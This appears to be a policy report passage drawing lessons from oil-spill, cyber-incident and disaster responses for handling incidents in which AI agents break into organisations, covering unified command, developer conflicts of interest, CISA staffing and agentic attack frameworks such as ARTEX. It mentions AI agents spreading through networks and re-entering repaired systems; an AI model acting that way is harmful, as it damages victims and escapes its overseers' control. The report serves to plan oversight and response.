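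Under the plan, the company that holds the lease or permit for an offshore well is the "responsible party". It is immediately responsible for the clean-up and liable for the damage and the government's response costs. A Federal On-Scene Coordinator supervises the work. In coastal waters, the coordinator is a Coast Guard officer chosen before any spill. If a spill is minor, the coordinator can let the company run the clean-up and just monitor it. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response. The company, the federal coordinator and a state coordinator sit in the unified command, but the federal coordinator decides when they disagree.

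The law includes the company because it knows its own equipment and because, if it pays for the work directly, the government does not have to sue to recover the money later. Both reasons apply equally to an AI developer.

The system works for ordinary spills. According to the Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), it had dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year since 1990. Deepwater Horizon was far larger than any of them. By 15 July, when BP closed the well, the response involved roughly 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels.

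### What BP controlled

The Coast Guard formally approved everything BP did, but BP ran the remotely operated vehicles at the wellhead, 5,000 feet down, and managed the ships above them. Those vehicles gathered nearly all the data and did nearly all the work on the well. Coast Guard officers told the Commission's staff that in the early days they had been more like observers than participants. BP spent five days trying to activate a failed safety valve before work started in earnest on a containment dome. The command received daily briefings, but they contained too little detail for anyone to challenge the company's choices.

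The Coast Guard's expertise was in oil floating on the surface. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the Commission's staff as finding that the agency that regulated drilling had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts. One of those employees compared the job to standing in a hurricane. BP itself had no tested way to stop a blowout in deep water except drilling a relief well, which takes months.

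The government gained real influence over the well only after it found people who could challenge BP's engineers. Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, went to BP's Houston headquarters with scientists from the national laboratories. At first they offered advice if BP wanted it. From late May or early June, after several of BP's attempts had failed, the company sought their approval before sending its plans to the national commander, Admiral Thad Allen. Eventually the team could veto BP's actions, even though the National Contingency Plan gave the Energy Department no role. The government also turned to engineers from other oil companies, because few people outside the industry understood blowouts.

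For AI, the equivalent would be engineers from one developer checking another's account of what its model is doing. Anthropic's staff could read the logs of an OpenAI agent much better than most federal employees. OpenAI would not want a competitor reading its transcripts, so the two companies would need to agree on confidentiality terms and a list of approved reviewers before an incident. Timing matters even more, because Chu's team took about six weeks to become influential and the whole break-in at Hugging Face lasted one weekend.

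### Who measures the damage

BP estimated early on that the well was leaking 1,000 barrels a day. That figure stood until 28 April, when scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration put the leak at 5,000. Government scientists later concluded that the flow had started at about 62,000.

Under the Clean Water Act, a company could owe $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 if it was grossly negligent. The oil flowed for 87 days, so every additional 1,000 barrels a day could add $87 million to BP's penalty, or $261 million for gross negligence. This gave BP a strong interest in a low estimate of the flow. BP also controlled access to the wellhead, where scientists had to take pictures and samples, and some of them were frustrated by what they saw as the company's total control over the information. This doesn't prove that BP deliberately underestimated the flow, but the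 government should never have depended on BP's estimate.

The error's effect on the response is harder to judge. Coast Guard officers insisted that they had assumed the worst from the start and would have done nothing differently. The Commission's staff were less sure, because the government declared a "Spill of National Significance" and appointed Allen only after the estimate had risen fivefold. Some responders admitted that for the first ten days they had expected BP to get the well under control.

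In an AI incident, the number of organisations the agents reached plays the same role as the flow rate. It determines how many people the command calls in, and the developer's legal exposure grows with it. Someone other than the developer should estimate it, using victims' logs as well as the developer's.

More generally, the staff suggest supervising a company most closely where its interests diverge from the public's. BP and the public both wanted the leak to stop, so BP could reasonably lead that work with expert oversight. But BP had a possible motive to favour dispersants, the chemicals that break oil into droplets, even where they caused ecological harm, because damage from thinly spread oil is harder to document than a blackened beach. An AI developer could have a similar motive to recommend wiping every affected machine, which gets a victim working again quickly but destroys evidence.

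### Working with the company in public

The Coast Guard was used to treating the company responsible for a spill as an ally in the response, and at first it held joint press conferences with BP. On 29 April a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner", and the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, immediately corrected the admiral. The interior secretary promised to keep a "boot on the neck" of the company. By the end of May the joint appearances had stopped, and Allen was briefing reporters alone.

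The public had some reason to think BP was in charge. One command post was in BP's headquarters and another in a BP training centre. In some chains of command, Coast Guard members reported to BP employees. Most of the workers residents saw on the beaches were BP's contractors. Even so, the Coast Guard's review team found "absolutely no evidence" of collusion and thought the two organisations had worked well together.

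People will be at least as suspicious of an AI company helping to run the response to its own accident as they have been of other companies in that role. A command that includes a developer should meet on government premises, have an official speak for it, and explain early that helping with the response does not protect the company from prosecution. Every official in the command should report to another official.

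### Why the states set up rival efforts

Gulf coast officials knew how to respond to hurricanes. Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief law, a governor runs the response and asks the federal government for money and supplies. The oil-spill plan instead puts a federal officer in charge, with the state taking part. Advisers to Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, reportedly spent days working out whether the act or the plan applied.

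Louisiana had a designated coordinator in the command, as the plan required. After about 11 days, Governor Jindal removed the coordinator and took the job himself, so every state decision had to go through his office. All five Gulf state governors took over the role at some point in the response. State officials had signed the contingency plans years earlier, but when a Coast Guard responder showed one of them a plan, the official said, "I didn't sign that." The responder took this to mean that nobody had ever explained the plan's contents.

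Parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties, played an even smaller part. The combined plan for the Gulf did not mention the role of local officials. A Coast Guard commander said parish representatives had often been invited to planning meetings but rarely came, while the parishes said nobody had invited them to spill exercises. The Coast Guard's reviewers blamed much of the later political pressure on the failure to involve local officials. They also found sections of the plans still marked "To Be Developed" after more than a decade.

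The worst fights were over boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil off a shoreline. Governor Jindal said Louisiana had asked for 5 million feet and received 786,185. Every state wanted its whole coast covered, and orders went out to "keep the parishes happy". Responders laid boom in tidal channels where the current made it useless, and some blew into the marshes it was supposed to protect. When responders tried to move equipment ahead of a hurricane, parish presidents issued orders forbidding them to remove it, and officials threatened Coast Guard responders with arrest.

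Federal leaders gave in to political pressure too. At the end of May, President Obama promised to triple the federal effort. Coast Guard officers thought they were already using everything they had, but they tripled the personnel anyway and wrote regular reports titled "Status on Tripling". The regional plan had approved in advance the use of dispersants on the surface, but as dispersants became controversial, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over decisions about them from the government's designated expert teams.

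BP's money made the rivalry worse. On 5 May the company gave $25 million each to Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, which was 100 times what a state could request from the federal oil-spill fund for clean-up costs. Two weeks later it gave another $70 million to promote tourism. It also gave individual Louisiana parishes $500,000 to $1 million. None of this money went through the command, and states and parishes used some of it to buy their own boom, which left less boom for the places where the command thought it would do most good.

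In a large AI incident, people who can trace what an agent did would be the scarce resource. If a developer paid every state and hospital group to hire its own investigators, the best-connected victims would get them first. The developer should still pay promptly, but it should send money for shared resources through the command's finance section, which can see who needs help most.

A governor facing an AI incident could also spend days on the question that Jindal's advisers faced. The National Incident Commander's account of the oil spill describes two overlapping federal frameworks for a major domestic incident, one in the oil-spill regulations and the other in a presidential directive. An AI incident that shut down hospitals could involve the federal cyber plan, the Stafford Act and the state's own emergency law. The state should decide which applies to which situation when it signs an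 agreement with the developer.

Relations improved after the Coast Guard sent senior officers to the parishes and coastal counties as liaisons. Alaska and San Francisco go further by providing for a local coordinator within the command. San Francisco's planners saw the need to address local concerns after a container ship spilled oil in the bay in 2007. A city whose emergency dispatchers use a developer's model should have a similar place in the command from the start.

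### What research says about the Incident Command System

The Coast Guard's review is surprisingly positive about the command. Many interviewees said that the Incident Command System had "worked as intended". The review team included federal and state officials, with advisers from the oil and clean-up industries and a conservation representative, and it did not set out to assign blame. Many interviewees also had a professional stake in the system. But their opinion is compatible with the staff's account of feuding governors and bypassed experts, because the system worked among responders who used it regularly and failed where they had to deal with people who did not know it or did not accept it.

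Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, used interviews, observation and documents to study how a large California fire department with a rigid hierarchy could stay reliable when conditions changed by the minute. They found that the hierarchy was more flexible than it looked. Commanders added or removed parts of the structure as a fire developed, and people switched roles. The authority to make a decision could move to whoever had the right expertise, whatever their rank. If a plan was failing, crews could regroup and switch to a new one. Firefighters could also improvise within limits that everyone understood.

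This flexibility depended on shared training and a shared understanding of the situation, which an AI engineer joining a command for the first time would lack. The study covered only one experienced department, so it cannot show how the system performs among people who have not worked together.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined how federal urban search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. It worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, when their tasks were routine and when few new groups and ways of working emerged during the response. Large disasters tend to produce such groups, as volunteers and companies arrive to help. The paper concluded that the federal government's effort to base all disaster management on the system would probably not succeed as intended.

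Moynihan (2009), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, compared case studies of several emergencies managed under the Incident Command System, including the 2001 attack on the Pentagon. The system places a single hierarchy over a network of independent organisations. Moynihan found that these organisations kept contesting who was in charge and had to rely on trust for much of what formal authority could not achieve. People who had worked together before an emergency had a large advantage.

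These findings support, but do not prove, the claim that the system works mainly among people who have trained together and accept its authority. None of the three studies was an experiment, and places where responders train together also tend to have more emergencies, more money and more experienced leaders, so it is hard to know how much the training itself helps. Chu's scientists are a partial counterexample, since they had no place in the oil-spill plan and still became some of the most useful people in the response. They had expertise that BP lacked or that was needed to check its work, and the White House backed them. They still took weeks to find their role, a delay that training could have shortened.

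### Companies that learn the system voluntarily

Companies can get some of that training without waiting for a law. ICS4ICS, short for Incident Command System for Industrial Control Systems, is a voluntary programme that adapts the system's standard roles and forms to cyberattacks on the computers that run factories, pipelines and power plants. An alliance within the International Society of Automation, a professional body for engineers, launched it in 2021 with CISA and response teams from more than 50 companies. The programme also runs exercises and gives credentials to people who qualify for particular roles.

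The programme shows that private companies will learn a public system when it helps them. It is much weaker evidence that this arrangement works, because it has no independent review of a major incident comparable to the reviews of Deepwater Horizon. Its members also tend to be victims of attacks, so they want the responders' help, while an AI developer that joined a command might be helping to build the case against itself.

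AI developers could adopt this command system with few changes. If an AI agent gets into a water plant's systems, the plant's operator and the agent's developer need the same things from each other in the first hour: a named commander, a shared list of objectives and somebody who can say what is safe to switch off. A developer could send a few of its on-call staff through the training this year and practise with a utility that already uses the system. Each company would need more than one trained employee, because someone with the training has to be on duty when an incident happens.

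### The Microsoft Exchange response

In March 2021, the federal government brought companies into a cyber response as formal partners. Hackers had been using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use to run their own email servers. The White House later linked the attackers to China's Ministry of State Security. The three lead agencies under the federal cyber plan formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. Psaki and Neuberger (2021), in *Statements by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, announced that a leadership meeting had included private companies for the first time, chosen for their knowledge of the incident. About ten companies took part, according to *Cybersecurity*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors.

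No member could overrule another, so each did its own part. Microsoft wrote the patches, CISA advised victims and the FBI investigated. The group's best-known result was a free one-click tool, which Microsoft produced after the White House asked for something simpler for small businesses that were struggling to fix their servers. The companies also helped officials see how many servers remained unpatched. By 19 April there had been enough progress for the White House to stand the group down. FCW's *White House stands down groups tackling SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* (2021) reported that Anne Neuberger, who led the response, said the partnership had set a precedent.

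CISA could order federal agencies to act, but it could only urge private businesses to do so. All 23 civilian agencies that GAO examined patched their affected servers or disconnected them. A patched server could still contain a hidden program that let the hackers back in, so the Justice Department obtained a court's permission to remove such programs from privately owned servers without waiting for their owners. SC Magazine's *White House closes SolarWinds Microsoft Exchange focus groups signaling return to normalcy* reported that Neuberger credited this operation, along with Microsoft's simpler patching, for the speed of the recovery.

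A similar operation could be essential after an AI incident. The developer may know exactly which program its agent left on a victim's machine, and a court can authorise the FBI to delete it even if the victim can't be reached. The Justice Department and the developers could prepare a standard application now, including the technical evidence a judge would need.

The group also had trouble sharing information. Officials told GAO that members worked at different classification levels, and that clearing law-enforcement or intelligence material for companies was slow. Their only shared channel was email, and they passed on much of the material by hand. These delays were already a problem with human hackers, so a joint command for AI agents would need a shared system that everyone can access from the first hour, with as little classified material in it as possible.

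The evidence that the Exchange response worked is weaker than the praise for it suggests. The federal plan calls for a review within 30 days after a coordination group dissolves, but officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of this one. MeriTalk reported that the White House's lessons included bringing companies in at "executive and tactical levels", which is sensible advice but comes from the people who ran the response. Microsoft was also an easier partner than an AI developer in trouble would be. Its product had the flaws, but someone else had carried out the attack, and its customers and the government wanted the same thing from it.

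### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The coordination group lasted about a month. CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 to make such cooperation permanent, using planning powers that Congress had granted in that year's defence authorisation act. Joining is voluntary and, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts. The Collaborative can draw up a joint plan, but each member decides whether to follow it.

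The Collaborative grew quickly, reaching 321 partner organisations from 12 kinds of critical infrastructure by May 2024, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). The committee's witnesses praised its work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when companies and officials exchanged intelligence in near real time. They also praised its response to the flaw in Log4j, software built into thousands of products. In both cases the companies had information the government needed, and the government had no reason to suspect them.

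The same committee found that after nearly three years, the Collaborative had no clear criteria for who could join or stay. It asked CISA to write some within 60 days and to keep a roster of each member's strengths. It also recommended exercises at least twice a year and less time on policy. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* noted that members had been complaining. A Mastercard executive chaired the subcommittee behind the recommendations, and several other members were from industry, so the criticism came largely from people who wanted the Collaborative to succeed.

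The Collaborative's most serious problem was on the government's side. In July 2025 a support contract lapsed, and the number of contractors it had from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported that CISA as a whole had already lost more than a third of its staff. In Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, defended the CISA division that manages relations with industry, arguing that without it the agency could not set up information-sharing agreements.

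CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* described organisations turning from CISA to industry alliances, consultants and other governments. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and AT&T helped found the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, and Geller linked its creation to operators' loss of faith in federal help. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA did not appear in the plans when the White House announced its AI task force in October 2026.

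A developer that joins a voluntary body therefore needs to know who still works there, since a 2024 contact list may be useless by now. Each side should call the other's emergency number at least once a month, at night as well as during the day, and tell the other when a key person leaves. The Collaborative's experience also weakens the case for having CISA host an AI command, although no other agency has as much practice working with so many companies.

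### What made cooperation possible

Private companies have joined public responses successfully when they had something the responders could not get elsewhere, such as Microsoft's ability to write patches. The government also needed people who could judge what the company told it. Without them, the Coast Guard's legal authority over BP gave it little control at the wellhead. Cooperation was easiest when the company's interests matched the public's on the task, and when the people involved already knew each other and the system they were using. A clear final decision-maker mattered far more in the Gulf, where the parties disagreed, than in the Exchange response, where they mostly agreed.

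A voluntary AI command would probably be enough to stop agents and warn victims in a moderate-sized incident. It would come under much more strain if the developer faced large damages, or if a governor wanted a model switched off and the company refused. Oil-spill law addresses those situations at least in part, but US law on AI says almost nothing about them.

| | Oil spill in US coastal waters | AI incident in the US, December 2026 | What a written agreement could do |
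|---|---|---|---|
| The company's place | The responsible party has a seat in the unified command | None set by law | Give the developer a role and limit what it may decide |
| Who pays | The company is liable for response costs and damages; a federal fund can pay first | Victims can sue or rely on contracts, which may take years | Commit the developer to pay for emergency work before anyone settles who was at fault |
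| Who directs | A federal coordinator, named before the spill | No single official | Name a lead agency, which can decide only what the members have agreed to |
| Plans made in advance | Regional plans, and response plans from the companies | Voluntary federal guidance, and whatever the developer has prepared | Require a joint plan that local officials have helped to write |

An agreement can fill many of these gaps, but only for the organisations that sign it, and a company that signs might still decide it is better off breaking the agreement. BP, by contrast, would still have had to pay for the spill if it had walked out of the command in June 2010.

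The Oil Pollution Act requires each operator to name a "qualified individual" with full authority to carry out a clean-up. That person can be a corporate officer, who also has a duty to shareholders to keep costs down. The Commission's staff discussed, but did not endorse, giving the job to an independent outsider who could use the company's resources. If Congress writes a law for AI incidents, it should not simply copy the oil law. It could require each large developer to pay and train an independent person in advance, who could order a model stopped when the company's own managers hesitate.

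## Recognising that public responders are overloaded, and what fails first

A joint command helps only if the public agencies in it have people to send. An agency can run short of staff for weeks before its leaders notice, because its staff stay busy and the delays fall on victims. Leaders can detect the shortage earlier with simple arithmetic.

### A simple load calculation

As an illustration, suppose an agency has 20 response crews and each incident occupies one crew for ten days. Together the crews can close two incidents a day. They can keep up with 1.5 new incidents a day. If three arrive each day, the queue grows by one a day, and after 14 days a new case waits a week for a crew. If the agency loses about a third of its crews, the remaining 13 can close only 1.3 incidents a day, so the queue grows even at 1.5 new incidents a day.

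| Crews | New incidents a day | Incidents the crews can close a day | Queue after 14 days | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 2 | None | None |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 7 days |
| 13 | 1.5 | 1.3 | About 3 | About 2 days |
| 13 | 3 | 1.3 | About 24 | About 18 days |

The table assumes that no cases are waiting on the first day and that, in the last three rows, every crew is already busy.

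A loss of crews is harder to notice than a surge in incidents. With 13 crews and 1.5 incidents a day, the queue grows by one case every five days, and a manager could blame a two-day wait on bad luck. After 90 days, 18 cases are waiting, and a new case waits two weeks.

A burst of incidents can also overload the agency even when the average rate is within its capacity. At 1.5 incidents a day, about 15 of the 20 crews are busy at any time, leaving five free. If an AI agent uses one flaw to break into 12 organisations on the same day, five of them get a crew at once and seven wait. The agency can handle only one extra incident every two days, so it needs about two weeks to clear that queue.

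An agency that cannot hire quickly can spend less time on each incident. If crews stop the harm and leave the full investigation until later, they might spend six days on each incident instead of ten. Twenty crews would then close 3.3 incidents a day, enough to keep up with three arriving a day. Thirteen crews would close only about 2.2, so an agency that had lost a third of its crews would also need outside help.

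The agency should compare the number of incidents opened and closed each day, and record the age of the oldest urgent request that nobody is working on. It could reasonably declare an overload when openings exceed closings for a week, or when an urgent request goes a day without a named person in charge. A developer can help the agency forecast its workload, because the developer's logs may show how many organisations its agents reached, even before most of those organisations have called anybody. If the developer reports 40 victims, an agency that closes two incidents a day knows it faces 20 days of work.

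### CISA's staff and strategy

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. The latest reported figure in June 2026 was 2,389, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026), a fall of about 28%. Other accounts put the loss at a third or more. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* cites an internal memo according to which virtually all of the agency's senior officials had left. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the cuts also reached the teams that simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

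In March 2026, 60% of CISA's workforce was on furlough during a budget shutdown at DHS, the agency's parent department. CISA could do little beyond responding to imminent threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. That month hackers wiped 200,000 devices at Stryker, a medical-device company, and delayed surgeries.

CISA is hiring again. On 25 November the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). Even if all the expected hires arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 300 fewer people than in January 2025. But the administration's 2027 budget proposes eliminating nearly 900 more positions.

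Officials say they want CISA to be better focused. The acting director, Nick Andersen, has talked about having the right people in the right roles instead of reaching a headcount target. In September, Andersen said the government cannot protect every system equally, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. Some outsiders partly agree. Ari Schwartz, a former Obama administration official, told CyberScoop that CISA's policy and operational staff had overlapped, but worried that the agency had lost some of its ability to send people to states and localities after an incident.

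In August Democrats in Congress asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to examine the effects of CISA's staffing cuts. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that industry leaders and state and local officials had told one senator of "reduced responsiveness and support". Much of the evidence that CISA now responds more slowly is testimony of this kind, and many of the witnesses are anonymous or have a political interest. But the testimony comes from both Republicans and Democrats, and from companies that want the agency to recover. Published response times would be better evidence than either side's statements.

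CISA's new strategy, *CISA 2030*, published on 26 October, directs resources to the infrastructure whose failure would do most harm to public safety, the economy or national security, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. An agency with fewer people needs such priorities, but the strategy does not identify which services will shrink, as The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) points out. CISA has until about Christmas to begin reviewing its services and until late April 2027 to produce a plan, so a town that includes CISA in its emergency plan this winter cannot be sure what help it will get.

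The strategy would also give less weight to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning preparations that work whatever the cause. That could be a mistake for AI incidents. Responders may not know for days whether they face a foreign hacker, a criminal or a company's test that got out of control, and an agency organised around pursuing adversaries may be slow to take a case that doesn't involve one. CISA does plan to build capacity in its ten regional offices, where former officials say it has lost people who knew the local operators.

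### Rising demand

On 30 November CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to carry out several stages of a cyberattack. According to MeriTalk, the agency had already responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not give a number. The agents use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but they let attackers reach more organisations faster.

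A Chinese group used ARTEX, the best known of these frameworks, to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). That is nearly 13 a day, more than six times what the 20 crews in the example could close. Clients of the insurance firm Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Cyprus Mail. One firm's clients do not represent the whole country, and a single fortnight can be unusual, but these reports more than doubled while CISA was short of hundreds of people. Most of the cases are presumably human misuse rather than control incidents, but the same public responders would have to deal with both.

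Even a well-staffed agency would arrive too late to stop many of these attacks. The FBI has seen ARTEX users go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. In its alert, CISA therefore asks every organisation to name people authorised to contain an attack. In a hospital, this means a night-shift technician must be allowed to disconnect a server without first getting the chief executive's approval.

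### State and local responders

Only 22% of state security chiefs felt confident that they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022, according to a survey reported in *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* (Jenkins, 2026). The survey measured confidence rather than performance, and some chiefs may have become more realistic. Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, said that potential intruders scan the state's networks more than a billion times a day. Utah uses an AI tool to search its traffic for trouble, but Fuller worries that this is not enough.

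Small utilities are worse off. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, described a water utility with one IT person responsible for everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. Watters sells security services, but his description is plausible. Agencies cannot fix this problem by issuing another bulletin. CyberScoop reports that two centres that share threat information with state and local governments have lost federal funding.

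A joint command could easily make things worse for a utility's only technician. If the developer, the FBI, CISA and the state each ask for an hourly update, the technician will spend the day answering calls. The command should assign one person to call each small victim, fill in the forms and pass the answers to everyone else.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

In November, a run of technical failures tested how well US officials and companies could find a cause under pressure. Investigators have not linked any of them to an attacker or an AI agent, but officials had to take both possibilities seriously while the systems were down.

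On Thursday 12 November many people around the world lost access to their Microsoft email for almost 24 hours. Microsoft traced the failure to a July fix with a hidden defect that could freeze its gateway servers under heavy load. Early that day an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also handled email, where about 14% of capacity was already out of use. When some servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the others, which then froze too. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) explains that safeguards meant to contain the failure did not work. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, to establish that the problem was missing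 servers and not a surge in traffic.

The Microsoft outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals in Britain, and some hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, so they asked people with urgent concerns to phone. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the tools connecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft email also returned errors.

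The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the US for about four and a half hours, the longest such halt since September 11, 2001. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, had been replacing an old copper connection at a remote site in Arkansas. Routers began flooding the network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

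Smaller failures followed. Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll, was down from Friday evening into Saturday, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). On Monday a software bug disrupted some banking services at JPMorgan Chase, and a fault at United Airlines delayed about 150 flights. On Tuesday Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA's classified internal network had outages.

### Hurried patching as an explanation

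Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the whole series to organisations rushing to patch and upgrade old systems, some of which were not coming back as expected. He linked the NSA outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, saying that AI now finds so many flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many at once, on systems that cannot handle that pace of change.

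The PHP flaws did cause a rush. The security firm Calif found them in August with an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI paid for. PHP's developers kept them secret while preparing a fix, but details leaked and the fix came out on 21 October. The NSA told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency took down the website hosting its own guidance. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The flaws were harder to exploit than they first seemed, though the rapid patching may also have prevented some damage.

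Hurried patching explains less of the November series than Clayton suggested. It is a plausible cause of the NSA outage, although the agency attributed that to scheduled maintenance. But the two largest failures involved Microsoft and the FAA's contractor, and neither company's published account mentions PHP. Microsoft had released its faulty fix gradually, and the fix ran worldwide for more than three months before it failed. The FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued.

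Former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). To reduce this pressure, CISA's Andersen announced a directive in June that would ask federal agencies to rank patches by risk instead of installing every one as fast as possible (Federal News Network, 2026, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*), though ranking helps only if most patches can wait.

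A CISA team led by Rob Karas compared the week of the failures with the previous 52 and found that outages were up only a little, MeriTalk (2026) reports. Karas's count does not measure how much harm the outages did, since an airspace closure and a website outage each count as one. Many people doubted that so many failures in one week could be a coincidence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that if it was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. But people were more likely to notice small failures after two enormous ones. The National Weather Service's website was down for about an hour on the Tuesday, which would not normally be included in a list of national emergencies.

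### Diagnosis under pressure

Officials and companies ruled out a cyberattack long before they could explain what had happened. Microsoft did so quickly, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, put the probability that it was not an attack at 98%. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations that did not know the cause could know that it was not an attack. Sometimes they can, for example if the failure began the moment a technician switched on a new router, but then they should tell the public what the evidence is. A statement such as "We have checked the logs at both sites and found no intruder, and we will report again at 18:00" gives people more reason to believe an official than a percentage does.

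The FAA's explanation kept changing. One critic listed the causes it had given as a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network, a router and data problems. On 1 December the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said in a preliminary account that a technician had forced an installation through despite a fault in the fibre line. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The accounts overlap, but the FAA and L3Harris each put more of the blame on someone else.

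The government and the contractor also disagreed about access to the evidence. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had refused to turn over its network logs. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris said that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters the day after the outage, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but not copy them. Bedford also said the agency had been unable to interview the technician.

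After an incident, an AI developer would, like L3Harris, have the best records and a strong reason to prefer one explanation. But it might not have a contract with the agency that needs those records, as L3Harris did. An agreement that promises officials "access" to logs should therefore specify whether and how soon they may copy them, and whether the staff involved will answer questions.

Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports Andersen's argument that people care more about whether water comes out of the tap than about why it stopped. That is a good reason to prepare for outages of every kind. During a control incident, however, responders need to know the cause before they restore everything, because an agent that is still running can break into the repaired system again. While they look for the cause, they should restore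 the most urgent services on separate equipment.

### When local government and communications fail together

Most of the organisations affected in November could still telephone for help, but many of those affected by Hurricane Katrina could not. The storm struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, flooded about 80% of New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people. A House of Representatives committee investigated the response in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), and the White House published its own review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

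The US system assumed that local governments would respond first, work out what they lacked and ask the state for it. The state would then ask the federal government. Hurricane Katrina disabled many local governments and their means of asking for help at the same time. It knocked out more than 3 million telephone lines and 38 emergency call centres. The mayor of New Orleans was working from a hotel and, according to the White House review, had no reliable contact with anyone outside it for nearly 48 hours. The mayor couldn't direct the city's responders or tell anyone what the city needed.

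The federal plan had an annex for catastrophes that let the government send help before anyone requested it. The House committee concluded that the homeland security secretary should have used it. Federal officials also struggled to understand what was happening. A FEMA official flew over the city on the day of the storm and reported serious flooding from a broken levee, but the White House discounted the early reports. The governors commanded the National Guard troops, while active-duty troops were under separate federal command. The committee also found that FEMA and DHS had too few trained and experienced staff.

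Responders who wait for requests may assume that places they haven't heard from are safe. If an AI incident disabled a county's network and telephones, that county might need the most help but be unable to ask for it. The command should use the developer's logs to list every organisation the agents reached, call each one that has gone quiet, and send somebody in person if nobody answers.

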